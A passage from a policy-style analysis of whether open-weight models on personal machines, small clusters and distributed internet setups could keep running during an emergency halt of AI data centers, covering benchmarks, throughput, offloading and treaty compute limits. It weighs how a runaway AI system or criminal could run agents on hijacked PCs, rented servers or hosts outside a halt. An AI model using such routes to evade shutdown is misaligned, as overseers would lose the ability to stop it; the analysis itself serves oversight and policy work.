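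A local model with a search engine can also look up what it doesn't know. This is the best reply to the argument from knowledge, and it is surely right for many questions. For example, a user who needs the energy content of coke can have the model find a reference table. Ordinary websites might keep running during a halt aimed at AI systems, and someone preparing for a halt could keep an encyclopedia and technical manuals on a disk.

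Search works less well when the model lacks the information to write a good query. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about "MCP", a standard way of connecting models to software. A model that hasn't been trained on the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead of "Model Context Protocol" and find nothing useful. The model also has to search when it needs to. Qwen3.5 27B gave wrong answers to at least 42% of the AA-Omniscience questions despite instructions to answer only when confident, so its confidence would be a bad guide to when to search. Its user could instead tell it to look up every factual claim, but that would add steps and text to process.

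AA-Omniscience forbids tools, so it can't show how much of the deficit search would remove. A direct test would give a small and a large model the same questions, with and without the same search tool. If the small model's accuracy rose nearly to the large one's, its weaker memory would matter little for ordinary research. It would matter more for work that depends on facts nobody thinks to look up, such as recognizing that an error message points to a known bug.

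### Long tasks

Small differences in reliability matter more on longer tasks. Suppose one model gets 99% of steps right and another gets 98%, and any mistake ruins the task. On a task of 10 steps, the two models succeed 90% and 82% of the time, which would look like a modest gap on most benchmarks. On a task of 100 steps, they succeed 37% and 13% of the time. Real agents can often notice a mistake and recover from it, which weakens the effect but doesn't reverse it. A benchmark of short questions will therefore understate the gap between two models on long tasks.

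METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. In November 2025, METR put the horizon of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 at 58 minutes, about the same as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about nine months earlier. For tasks that the model completes 80% of the time, K2's horizon was only 15 minutes. If a model had a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, or 19 minutes for K2, so this simple account of how mistakes accumulate is roughly right.

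K2 was apparently still the latest Chinese model METR had tested by the following spring. Its nine-month lag agrees with the 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, as expected, since METR's tasks are one of those eight benchmarks. K2's result confirms that open-weight models can lag further on long tasks than on exam questions. But with a trillion parameters, K2 is far too large for a personal machine, and its result doesn't show whether smaller models lag further still.

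Version 5 of the Intelligence Index, which emphasizes long tasks, is the best available evidence on that. Small open models typically do badly on it, with a median score of 11 for models between 4 and 40 billion parameters, compared with 23 for those above 150 billion. Qwen3.8 27B scores 20, well above others of its size and close to the typical large model, but far below K3.1 Pro.

Reasoning for longer doesn't help the local model much. Qwen3.8 27B scores 10 without reasoning, 16 at its low setting and 20 at its highest, a gain of 4 points from low to highest. Closed models gain far more from the same step. IT之家 reports gains of 20 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 23 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 29 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Even at low effort, Opus 5.5 would score about 35, far above the local model's best. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because companies define their settings differently and a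 model near the bottom of a scale has fewer tasks within its reach. But they suggest that extra computation soon stops helping a small model finish more long tasks.

A larger model doesn't always score higher, either. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scores 17 at its low setting, 3 points less than Qwen3.8 27B at its highest. The local model wrote about four times as much text over the whole index, 128 million tokens compared with 32 million, so the user has to be willing to wait.

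There is also evidence that small models can do better on long tasks than their overall level suggests. Qwen3.5 27B beat GPT-5 on work with tools in April, and Gemma 4 31B beat GPT-5 at low effort by 36% to 27% on Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of tasks in a computer terminal. GPT-5 was eight months old by then, and developers had since learned a good deal about training models to act as agents.

Those results suggest that small models need not be poor agents. Within a year, better training greatly improved the performance of models of about 30 billion parameters on multi-step work, though it seems to do much less for their factual knowledge. However, large open models benefit from the same training, so progress against last year's frontier doesn't mean that local models are gaining on today's large ones. The tests in April were also easier than those in version 5. A local model may do well on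 tasks of a few dozen steps and still fail at most tasks of several hundred.

### Real work

Most published results on the benchmarks closest to paid work are for large models. In GDPval-AA, models produce documents and other deliverables for tasks from 44 occupations, and judges compare the results in pairs. On the July version, Kimi K2.6 was rated 1,190 and GPT-5.5 1,494, which implies that judges would prefer GPT-5.5's work about 85% of the time. K2.6 had trailed by only 6 points on the Intelligence Index in April, so a modest gap on an average of tests can evidently accompany a large gap in the quality of finished work.

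Large open models then closed that gap quickly. GLM-5.2, released in June, was rated 1,514, and Kimi K3 reached 1,668 in July, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 1,600 and behind Claude Fable 5 at 1,760. Alibaba's 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 Max did better still in August, according to The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*. It did so by taking 64 steps per task instead of 14, and the amount of text it had to read grew fifteenfold. A small model on a laptop could take the same approach, but the user would have to wait a very long time.

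FrontierCode 2.0 tests models on 132 changes to real open-source projects. It grades each change on whether the project's maintainers would accept it, so code that runs can still fail if it is sloppy or alters more than it should. In late October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the best score of any model with published weights, at 28%. IT之家 gives 25.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at its high setting and 25.5% for K3.1 Pro. Some large open models therefore match strong closed ones on this test, although Opus 5.5 leads. Lambert had predicted in February that open models would stay close in coding, because public code is plentiful and a program can check much of the work. Those conditions should help small models too, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a large model, so its score doesn't show how well small ones perform.

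Companies' use of open-weight models is another sign that these models do real work. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which hosts such models for other businesses, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. They argue that hardly anyone used DeepSeek's R1 for valuable work in early 2025, whereas K3 and GLM-5.3 can handle many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. Yet Cloutier and colleagues prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own daily work, even though K3 scores higher on the benchmarks they chose. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and largely to the limits of benchmarks.

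That preference is an anecdote, and so is most of what people say about using local models. Willison called Qwen3.8 27B "truly astonishing" in August, but he was reacting to its Intelligence Index score, not to work it had done. One programmer with access to both Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.6 27B sometimes chooses Qwen, the local model, because it handles much of the boring work but needs such close supervision that the programmer keeps understanding the code. The same programmer finds frontier models clearly better when nobody looks at the code.

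If that experience is typical, the size of the gap depends on whether a skilled person supervises the model. A skilled criminal who checks every step could get much of the benefit of a larger model from a local one. An AI system acting on its own across home computers would have nobody to catch its mistakes, and small models appear to be weakest at this kind of long, unsupervised task.

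## How much work can a personal machine get out of its model?

A top-end gaming card can generate as much text in a day as a heavy professional user of AI uses. But it only has enough memory to run a handful of agents at once, while a data-center server can run hundreds. Benchmark scores don't reflect this difference, because testers usually run models on fast servers and let them generate long outputs.

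### Why models need so many tokens

A reasoning model uses more computation the longer it writes before answering. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) treats benchmark scores as rising with the logarithm of the computation used, until they approach their maximum. Until then, each doubling of computation should add about the same number of points.

Scores from April 2026 fit this pattern. According to Artificial Analysis, Qwen3.5 27B scored 37 on the Intelligence Index without reasoning and wrote 25 million tokens, while with reasoning it scored 42 and wrote 98 million. Gemma 4 31B rose from 32 to 39 as its output grew from 7.1 million tokens to 39 million. Both models gained about 2.5 to 3 points each time their output doubled.

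Meta's Muse Glimmer, which is about the same size as Qwen3.5 27B, writes about 75 tokens a second on an RTX 5090. At that speed, writing 98 million tokens in a single stream would take 15 days, and the version without reasoning would take about four. The cloud company Qubrid reports that Meta measured 26.6 tokens a second on a laptop with Apple's M5 Max. At that speed, the 98 million tokens would take six weeks.

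Agents also read a lot of text. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts an average request from a coding agent at about 25,000 tokens of input and models it as producing 1,000 tokens of output. Long coding sessions can reach several hundred thousand tokens. The KV cache for that text takes up memory for as long as the agent is working.

A gaming card still produces plenty of tokens for one person. Running day and night at 75 tokens a second, it generates about 6.5 million tokens a day. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple lets some of its software engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day, which would buy about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7. The card could match that volume, though with a weaker model.

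More efficient models don't necessarily shorten the wait for the best results. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, but the cost of running the benchmarks stayed flat or rose because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. Someone with an old graphics card can therefore do the same work faster than a year ago, but may still wait just as long for results on the hardest tasks that current models can handle.

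### Serving many requests at once

Batching uses the time that a chip serving a single user would spend waiting for weights. The program collects several requests, reads the weights once and uses them to produce the next token of every request. Each request has its own KV cache, however, so the time for one step is roughly:

> time per step = (bytes of weights + requests × bytes of cache per request) ÷ memory bandwidth

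Epoch AI worked through an example with Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so fetching the model's 500 GB of weights takes 0.87 milliseconds. Each user with about 8,500 tokens of text adds only 0.28 GB of cache, which takes 0.0005 milliseconds to fetch. Going from 100 users to 800 therefore lengthens each step by just over a third, and total output rises almost sixfold. Beyond about 870 users, the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching, and adding users no longer increases total output.

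Real systems fall short of these ideal figures. Epoch calibrated its model against published test runs and estimated that the rack could generate about 400,000 tokens a second while giving each user at least 35. That is about 5,600 tokens a second per chip, or 160 times the minimum for one user.

A gaming card gains from batching too. LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports speeds for one request and for eight at once in SGLang, a program that runs language models. The last two columns add drafting, in which Muse Glimmer's helper model, DFlash, guesses tokens ahead.

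| Hardware and weight format | One request | Eight requests, total | One request, with drafting | Eight requests, total, with drafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, NVFP4 (4-bit) | 63.9 | 501 | 236.4 | 1,452 |
| RTX 5090, Q4_K_M (4-bit) | 72.6 | 230 | 140.7 | 332 |
| Nvidia B300, 16-bit | 91.8 | 721 | 308.5 | 1,261 |
| Apple M5 Pro, Q4_K_M (4-bit) | 15.3 | 52.6 | not available | not available |

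In the NVFP4 format, eight simultaneous requests produce 7.8 times as much text as one, so each runs almost as fast as it would alone. With Q4_K_M on the same card, the gain is only 3.2 times, probably because the software handles batches less efficiently in that format. With eight requests and drafting, the gaming card beats the B300, a far more expensive data-center chip. But eight requests leave most of a B300's capacity unused, and LMSYS had optimized its software specifically for the gaming card.

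The B300's advantage is that it can hold many more requests. vLLM's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a guide to running the model with another program, reports that a single RTX 5090 can hold a 25 GB version of the weights and a KV cache of 179,647 tokens. Eight requests sharing that cache could have about 22,000 tokens each, roughly the length of one long reasoning answer. Four GB300 chips have room for 26.8 million tokens, or 37 times as many per chip as the RTX 5090.

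Batching a few requests also helps a mixture-of-experts model less than a dense one. Different requests often need different experts, so each added request makes the chip read more weights. Epoch AI notes that for Kimi K2.6, this effect lasts until the batch reaches about 100 requests. A laptop running a few requests at once on such a model would get a smaller boost than a gaming card gets with the dense Muse Glimmer.

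### Guessing several tokens ahead

DFlash predicts 15 tokens in a single pass, according to vLLM. It has only five layers and bases its predictions partly on internal results from five of the main model's 52 layers. Because the main model checks every prediction, drafting doesn't lower the quality of the text. Meta measured a threefold speedup on the RTX 5090, which suggests that each pass of the main model yielded a little over three tokens on average.

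Meta's figures may overstate the gain in ordinary use. Qubrid points out that Meta tested one user at a time with "greedy" decoding, in which the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Greedy decoding makes the text easier to guess, but vLLM advises against using it with Muse Glimmer. The gain was also smaller on Apple's M5 Max, from 26.6 to 50.2 tokens a second, perhaps because its graphics processor has less spare computing capacity for checking guesses.

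Drafting and batching use the same idle computing capacity, so their gains don't fully multiply. In LMSYS's tests of the NVFP4 version on the RTX 5090, drafting made a single request 3.7 times as fast but raised the output of eight simultaneous requests only 2.9 times. Drafting also takes memory. The drafting model, DFlash, is 5.1 GB and, according to vLLM, didn't fit on one RTX 5090 with the 25 GB weights. LMSYS used an 18 GB version of the weights instead. On a 24 GB card, even Meta's smallest build would leave almost no room for text once the drafting model was loaded.

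If the speeds held up over long answers, drafting would cut the 15-day run on the RTX 5090 to about five days. Also running eight requests at once would cut it to about 19 hours. A benchmark's questions can run at the same time because they don't depend on one another.

### How many agents can run at once?

The table below gives rough estimates for agents that each write 35 tokens a second, which Epoch AI considers about the slowest acceptable speed. The columns show how much text each agent has in its context.

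| Hardware and model | 8,000 tokens | 25,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 with Muse Glimmer | 22 | 7 | 1 |
| One eight-chip server with Kimi K2.6 | 1,300 | 400 | 33 |
| A data center equal to 700,000 H100s, with Kimi K2.6 | 46 million | 14 million | 1.2 million |

The first row divides vLLM's 179,647 tokens by the length of each agent's text. Memory limits the card more than speed does. At 1,452 tokens a second, the card would be fast enough for about 40 agents, but each would have room for only about 4,000 tokens. A MacBook Pro with an M5 Max has plenty of memory but is limited by speed. With drafting, it writes Muse Glimmer's text at 50 tokens a second for one user, which is fast enough for one agent and perhaps a few more with batching.

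The other rows start from Epoch AI's estimate that the world's 48,000 racks of GB200 and GB300 chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token inputs, 6 billion with 25,000-token inputs and 500 million with 128,000-token inputs. The figure for an eight-chip server is a ninth of an average rack's output. The largest known data center in mid-2026 was Amazon's New Carlisle site for Anthropic, which Epoch estimated had the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips. One GB200 has about 2.5 times an H100's peak arithmetic speed, so the site counts here as nearly 3,900 racks of GB200s. Epoch's *Our latest work* now names SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest AI data center.

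These numbers could easily be several times too high or too low. Epoch's estimate assumes that the server rereads each agent's whole text for every 1,000 tokens written. Servers that keep the cache between steps should be able to run more agents. The figures for the gaming card leave out reading time, so the table probably understates the data center's lead.

The rows also use different models. If the server ran a model as small as the card's, it could run more copies when the texts are short. In a standard industry test, the cloud company Lambda got 130,008 tokens a second from eight B200 chips running Llama 3.1 8B. For a model with almost four times as many parameters, that scales down to about 35,000 tokens a second, enough for 1,000 agents. Per chip, the server would run more than five times as many agents as the gaming card.

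Epoch's own forecast of the number of agents has a similar order of magnitude. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory to estimate how many AI chips manufacturers could make. They concluded that two years' worth of chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives the upper bound as nearly 2 billion.

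### Are there enough personal machines to make up for it?

A single gaming card is much less powerful than a server, but people own many of them. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that manufacturers made close to 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, mostly for video games. Most of these would have far too little memory for a 27-billion-parameter model. A reliable count of the cards with 24 GB or more is hard to find, so any total for capable consumer hardware is a guess.

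The number of cards needed to match the data centers is easier to work out. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI puts growth since 2022 at about 3.3 times a year, and its more recent figure for 8-bit arithmetic is 2.6 times. At those rates, the total would reach the equivalent of 40 to 50 million H100s around the end of 2026.

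An RTX 5090 has about half the memory bandwidth of an H100, and an RTX 3090 has a little over a quarter. Matching the bandwidth of 40 million H100s would take about 75 million RTX 5090s or 145 million RTX 3090s. There are surely far fewer of either, because such cards are expensive. If people owned 10 million cards like the RTX 3090, an illustrative figure, their combined bandwidth would equal that of 2.8 million H100s, or about 7% of the data-center total.

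Even this comparison overstates what consumer hardware can do. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. It estimates how many agent requests a chip can handle at once when each has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process. An RTX 5090 lacks the memory to handle even one such request with Qwen3.8 27B at 4 bits unless the user also compresses the cache.

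The gap between data centers and personal machines is also widening faster than growth in raw computing power suggests. Li used the index in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that capacity for agents had grown nearly twice as much as 8-bit computing power. A Russian news report on the study, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 times for growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026. In Li's model, one GB300 can do the work of eight H200s, the previous generation of chips, but a GB300 running Kimi K3 produced only about half the modeled output. Li expects growth to slow, partly because Nvidia's next platform should improve on the GB300 by a factor of only about 2.2.

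During a halt, the data centers would be off, so the absolute amount of computing power in personal machines would matter more than their share of the world's total. A 24 GB card has room for about four copies of Qwen3.8 27B with 25,000 tokens each, so the 10 million cards in the illustration could in principle run 40 million agents. That is a large number, even if each agent is much weaker than one running Kimi K3.1 Pro.

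But those cards belong to millions of people, who would mostly keep using them for games and their own work. A criminal or a runaway AI system could use only the machines it owned, rented or hijacked. With 10,000 hijacked PCs, it could run about 40,000 agents, roughly as many as 100 eight-chip servers could run with Kimi K2.6.

### Which work can machines share?

Separate machines are most useful for jobs that consist of many small, independent tasks, such as translating a library, writing personalized scam emails or searching thousands of programs for bugs. Twice as many machines finish such a job in about half the time, and they hardly need to communicate.

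Separate machines can also make many attempts at one problem. If a model solves it with probability p on each independent attempt, then after n attempts:

> chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. In practice, a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the attempts aren't fully independent. Repeated attempts work best when a quick check can pick out the correct answer, such as running a program to see whether it works. They don't help if the problem is beyond the model.

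A long chain of reasoning is much harder to divide, because each step depends on the one before. At 75 tokens a second, a chain of a million tokens takes 3.7 hours, and a million other PCs can't make it any shorter. Data centers have the same difficulty. In spot checks that Epoch AI reported in May, GPT-5.5 wrote about 30 to 35 tokens a second and Claude Opus 4.7 about 40 to 45. An RTX 5090 running Muse Glimmer is faster than either, so on this kind of work a home user loses out on the quality of the model rather than its speed. (Most personal machines are much slower than an RTX 5090, as the phone models' low scores under a one-minute limit showed.)

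Dividing a hard problem among a team of agents falls in between. The futurist Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that adding agents can solve many problems faster, but that the gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly and may stop. He acknowledges having less experimental data than he would like.

A small experiment also found that adding more agents doesn't always help. Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, a Croatian article, describes a study by researchers linked to NTT Research and Harvard in which each agent saw part of a national flag and the group had to agree on the country. Groups of 16 did best. Smaller groups didn't gather enough evidence, and larger ones split into opposing camps whose members confirmed each other's guesses. The best number may differ for other tasks, such as writing software or attacking a network.

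The introduction to Naam's essay mentions two striking counterexamples: the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of agents, and OpenAI's reported solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, which many people also attribute to a large swarm. Both involved OpenAI's models, which are far more capable than anything that fits on a gaming card. Agents on home PCs could easily exchange messages over the internet, since text requires little bandwidth, but it is unclear whether 27-billion-parameter models could coordinate well enough to do anything comparable.

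## Can the largest open models run beyond the reach of a data-center shutdown?

They can, but slowly and at a high price. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the best open-weight models, has run on a single machine with one gaming card and a lot of ordinary memory. Kimi K3 has run on four desktop Macs, at about an eighth of its speed on data-center chips. Separate machines can also run a large model together over the internet, usually at around one token a second. Some data centers might also keep running through a halt, because turning one off takes a willing operator or a government able to make the operator comply.

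### Which hosts could a halt reach?

The developers are the easiest hosts to stop. Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba sell access to their own models, and the Chinese government could order all three to stop.

But any other company can serve an open-weight model without its developer's help, as Fireworks does in the United States. A Chinese order wouldn't bind Fireworks, and an American order wouldn't bind a host in a third country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by MIRI researchers, argues that a halt must cover every country to work. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up.

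Those delays apply to building new models. A host outside the agreement wouldn't need to catch up on model development to run Kimi K3.1 Pro, since it may already have the weights. A halt that leaves out one country with enough servers would not delay the use of released models.

A cloud company can turn off the servers it rents out, but it may not know which customers are running AI models on them. It would have to identify those customers or cut off everyone, including businesses unrelated to the emergency. Barnett and colleagues suggest that cloud providers verify their customers' identities, mainly to keep a runaway AI system from renting computers.

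Companies and universities also run models on their own servers, which governments would have to find. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find a site with 100,000 AI chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Officials could use sales records, mandatory reporting and interviews with the technicians who build data centers, but all of these take time. The draft treaty gives countries 120 days to list their chip clusters and move them into declared facilities.

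An emergency stop would have to happen much faster, so it would depend on an existing list. Officials also can't just send a shutdown signal to the chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that secure controls built into the hardware are two to five years away, and they know of no significant recent progress. Halting a model that runs in a data center is therefore technically easy, but only once the right people have agreed to it and know the address.

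### Which machines would halt proposals cover?

Barnett and colleagues don't say how large a group of chips must be before governments should monitor it. They rate the technology for setting limits on computing power as ready, but expect deciding which data centers to monitor will take significant work.

The draft by Scher and colleagues would require countries to keep any set of chips in a monitored facility if it has more computing power than 16 H100s, or more than the 1,280 GB of accelerator memory that 16 H100s have. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, have a connection faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together over a network. Smaller sets could stay where they are.

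Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any individual would exceed the limit by accident. Scher and colleagues say they chose this limit partly because lower ones would be increasingly hard to enforce, though they might reduce it to eight.

| Hardware | Accelerator memory | Large open model it can hold | Covered by the draft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with eight B300 chips | just over 2,000 GB | Kimi K3 | yes |
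| Two servers with eight H100 chips each | 1,280 GB | Kimi K2.6 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | no, but exactly at the limit |
| Four Mac Studios with 512 GB each | 2,048 GB, shared | Kimi K3 | unclear |
| Machine with one RTX 4090 and 512 GB of ordinary memory | 24 GB | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | no |
| Gaming PC with one RTX 5090 | 32 GB | none | no |

The memory limit happens to separate the best open model from the rest. Any set of graphics cards or AI chips with enough memory to hold Kimi K3 (1,560 GB) is over the limit, and the same should be true of K3.1 Pro. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (510 GB) fits on a single server with eight H100s, which any company could own without telling anyone. On the Intelligence Index in November, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored halfway between Qwen3.8 27B and K3.1 Pro.

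"Accelerator memory" is ambiguous for the Macs because their graphics processors can use nearly all of the machine's memory but share it with the other components. Four Mac Studios, which together can hold the largest open model, exceed the limit if shared memory counts and are exempt if it doesn't.

Scher and colleagues designed the limit to prevent the training of new models, so these gaps are less of an oversight than they seem. A training run large enough to be illegal under the treaty would take about two years on 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using open-weight models already released, and hope to act before any of those models is dangerous.

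Waiting would also make the limit less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. To give the same protection, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. They want to restrict AI research partly because they expect this trend would otherwise make ordinary computers dangerous eventually.

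### Keeping the weights in ordinary memory

A PC's main memory is cheaper than a graphics card's and comes in much larger amounts. Keeping some of a model's weights there while running it is called offloading. The simplest version copies each layer to the graphics card when it is needed, which is very slow for a large dense model. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) calculates a best case of 11 seconds per token for a 175-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, because all 350 GB of weights must cross a 31.5 GB/s connection for every token.

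Mixture-of-experts models make offloading far more practical, because the machine reads only a few experts for each token. The parts that every token uses can stay on the graphics card, while the experts stay in main memory, where the main processor can run them.

In December 2026, a company called Axel Labs reported a striking result of this kind, which Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) describes in detail. Axel Labs ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on one RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, in a machine with an AMD server processor. The model used 22.7 of the card's 24 GiB and 468 GiB of main memory. Axel Labs didn't compress the model any further, so there should be no loss of accuracy compared with the published version. (It counts 748 billion parameters, while Artificial Analysis counts 552 billion, perhaps because only one of them includes the model's built-in lookup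 memory.)

The speed varied with the task:

| Task | Wait for the first token | Speed after that |
|---|---|---|
| 18 short writing and coding requests | not given | 42.8 tokens a second |
| Code for an animated drawing, 6,862 tokens | 4.5 seconds | 78.8 tokens a second |
| Finding three values in a log of 128,000 tokens | 197 seconds | 59.7 tokens a second |

These speeds are plausible. Helix, an AI infrastructure company, says the model uses 16 billion parameters to write each token. Most of them are probably 4-bit expert weights, so the machine would read roughly 10 GB per token. A server processor of this type can read its memory at up to about 460 GB/s, which allows about 46 tokens a second. Any weights on the graphics card would raise that limit. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* describes a built-in component that drafts five tokens at a time. Code is easy to predict, so drafting may explain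 why the drawing went faster than the short requests.

Still, the numbers are Axel Labs' own, and nobody else can fully check them because the company hasn't released its software. It tested one request at a time, so the results don't show how many agents the machine could run at once. The long wait in the third test would also slow an agent that often has to read new material.

Axel Labs doesn't report the machine's cost or power use. As a rough guide, a Mac Studio with about the same amount of memory cost around $16,000 before Apple stopped selling it, and server memory has become much more expensive this year, so this machine would likely cost five figures. A small business or a rich hobbyist could afford one, though it isn't a personal machine in the usual sense. It would also fall far below the limit in the draft treaty. If the result holds up, it is the best counterexample to the premise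 that large open models need data centers.

Kimi K3 is much harder to run this way. A user reported getting 4 tokens a second on a machine with 768 GB of main memory and two RTX 5090s, according to 0dev, a blog about local models. The machine has only about half the memory the published weights need, so the user must have either compressed the model to less than 2.4 bits per parameter, which can damage its reasoning, or read part of it from disk.

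A used server with 1.5 TB of memory could hold the published version of K3. A Hugging Face user estimated that such a server, with a memory bandwidth of 300 to 340 GB/s, would generate 3 to 6 tokens a second. K3 reads 52 GB from memory for each token, so that bandwidth allows at most about 6 tokens a second. The top of the estimate therefore looks optimistic, but the bottom is reasonable.

### Reading the weights from disk

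A machine with too little memory to hold a model can keep the model's experts on disk and load the ones it needs for each token. Willison (2026) reported in March that hobbyists had used this method to run the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 on a MacBook Pro with 96 GB of memory. Another hobbyist ran the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens a second.

A developer has since done the same with Kimi K3 on a laptop. According to their description on Hugging Face, K3 has to read about 17 GB of expert data per token, which takes more than half of the time. A fast laptop disk reads around 7 GB a second, so each token would take between 2.4 and 5 seconds, and a 20,000-token answer would take 14 to 27 hours.

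Technically, no open-weight model is too large to run on a personal machine. A laptop running K3 could produce an occasional answer overnight, but an agent task with hundreds of steps would take weeks or months.

### Several machines in one room

A faster option is to connect several machines that together have enough memory for the whole model. With good cables, they can split each layer and compute the parts at the same time.

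The AI tool company MindStudio describes a test in which four Mac Studios, which cost about $16,000 each when purchased, ran Kimi K3. They processed the prompt at 238 tokens a second and generated output at 14.7 tokens a second, taking about four hours to build a web app. A cloud service running GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 took 15 minutes with the same prompt, though it used different models as well as different hardware.

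Nobody can easily buy that setup today, because Apple no longer sells Mac Studios with so much memory. In a Hugging Face discussion of K3's requirements, one contributor recommends 16 of Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop computers instead. With 128 GB of memory each, they would have about 2 TB in total, cost a little over $100,000 and draw up to 2,500 watts. This is an untested estimate, and the contributor expects the price to rise. Using 21 or 22 H100s would cost over $650,000 at 2025 prices and exceed the treaty's limit.

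LMSYS ran K3 on data-center hardware at about 113 tokens a second for a single request, or 423 with drafting. The table shows how the difference affects one long answer.

| Setup for Kimi K3 | Approximate cost | Tokens per second, one request | Time for 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop reading experts from disk | several thousand dollars | 0.2 to 0.4 (estimate) | 14 to 27 hours |
| 768 GB of memory and two RTX 5090s | $14,000 for the cards alone | 4 (user's report) | 83 minutes |
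| Four Mac Studios | $64,000 when on sale | 14.7 | 23 minutes |
| Sixteen DGX Sparks | just over $100,000 | no test available | unknown |
| Data-center chips, with drafting | hundreds of thousands of dollars | 423 | 47 seconds |

Four Macs are slow for a company with many users, but not for a small group with one important task. Tenten's *How to Run Kimi K2.5 Locally on Mac Studio M3 Ultra* cites a December 2025 test by hardware reviewer Jeff Geerling, in which a similar cluster ran the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking at about 28 tokens a second. The cluster also used little electricity, drawing less than 500 watts, which is less than one RTX 5090 draws at full load.

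Premise 2, that the largest open models need data centers, is therefore true only of serving them quickly or to many people. Someone who can spend as much as a luxury car costs can run Kimi K3 at home. Few people probably do, because the machines are expensive and hard to find. That is more reassuring if the emergency involves mass use of AI than if it involves a few determined people.

### Spreading a model across the internet

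Few people own $64,000 worth of computers, but many own a gaming graphics card. In principle, strangers could each hold part of a large model on their own card and run the model together over the internet.

When a model is split across machines on home connections, each machine usually runs a set of consecutive whole layers. The first machine processes a token through its layers and sends the result to the second, and so on. This is called pipeline parallelism, and each machine's share is a stage. Home connections are too slow to split each layer across machines, because the machines would have to exchange results several times per layer.

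The results passed between stages are small. In a model the size of GPT-3, they take up 24 KB per token. The trouble is the delay at each stage. A language model can't start on the next token until it knows the current one, so every token must pass through the whole chain before the next can begin:

> tokens per second = 1 ÷ (number of stages × time per stage)

Ten stages at 50 milliseconds each take half a second per token, which allows two tokens a second. Adding machines doesn't help a single user, since a longer chain adds delays. Faster graphics cards don't help much either if most of the 50 milliseconds goes to sending data.

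Borzunov and colleagues built Petals, the best-known system of this kind, and tested it on BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters. Fourteen servers in Europe and North America, some privately owned and some in university labs, generated 0.83 tokens a second. That was several times faster than the theoretical maximum of 0.18 for offloading on one graphics card, but too slow for comfortable conversation.

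Controlled tests confirm that delay matters more than bandwidth. With 12 simulated servers, cutting the bandwidth from 1 gigabit to 100 megabits a second had no effect on speed. Raising the round-trip delay from under 5 milliseconds to 100 milliseconds cut the speed from 1.24 tokens a second to 0.57.

Home computers also drop out without warning, and each holds part of the KV cache for the text so far. If one disappears, a simple system has to start the text again. Petals, the system built by Borzunov and colleagues, avoids this by having the user's machine keep a copy of everything it sent to each stage, so that a replacement can rebuild the missing cache. In a test on a small model with 1,024 tokens of text, where one transfer in 1,000 failed, Petals ran at 7.8 tokens a second, compared with 0.5 for the simple system.

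More recent systems have mostly improved on Petals by modest factors. *Parallax* (2025) chooses which machines hold which layers and finds the fastest chain of machines for each request. According to *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026), the slowest 1% of responses from Parallax were up to 2.6 times faster than those from earlier systems.

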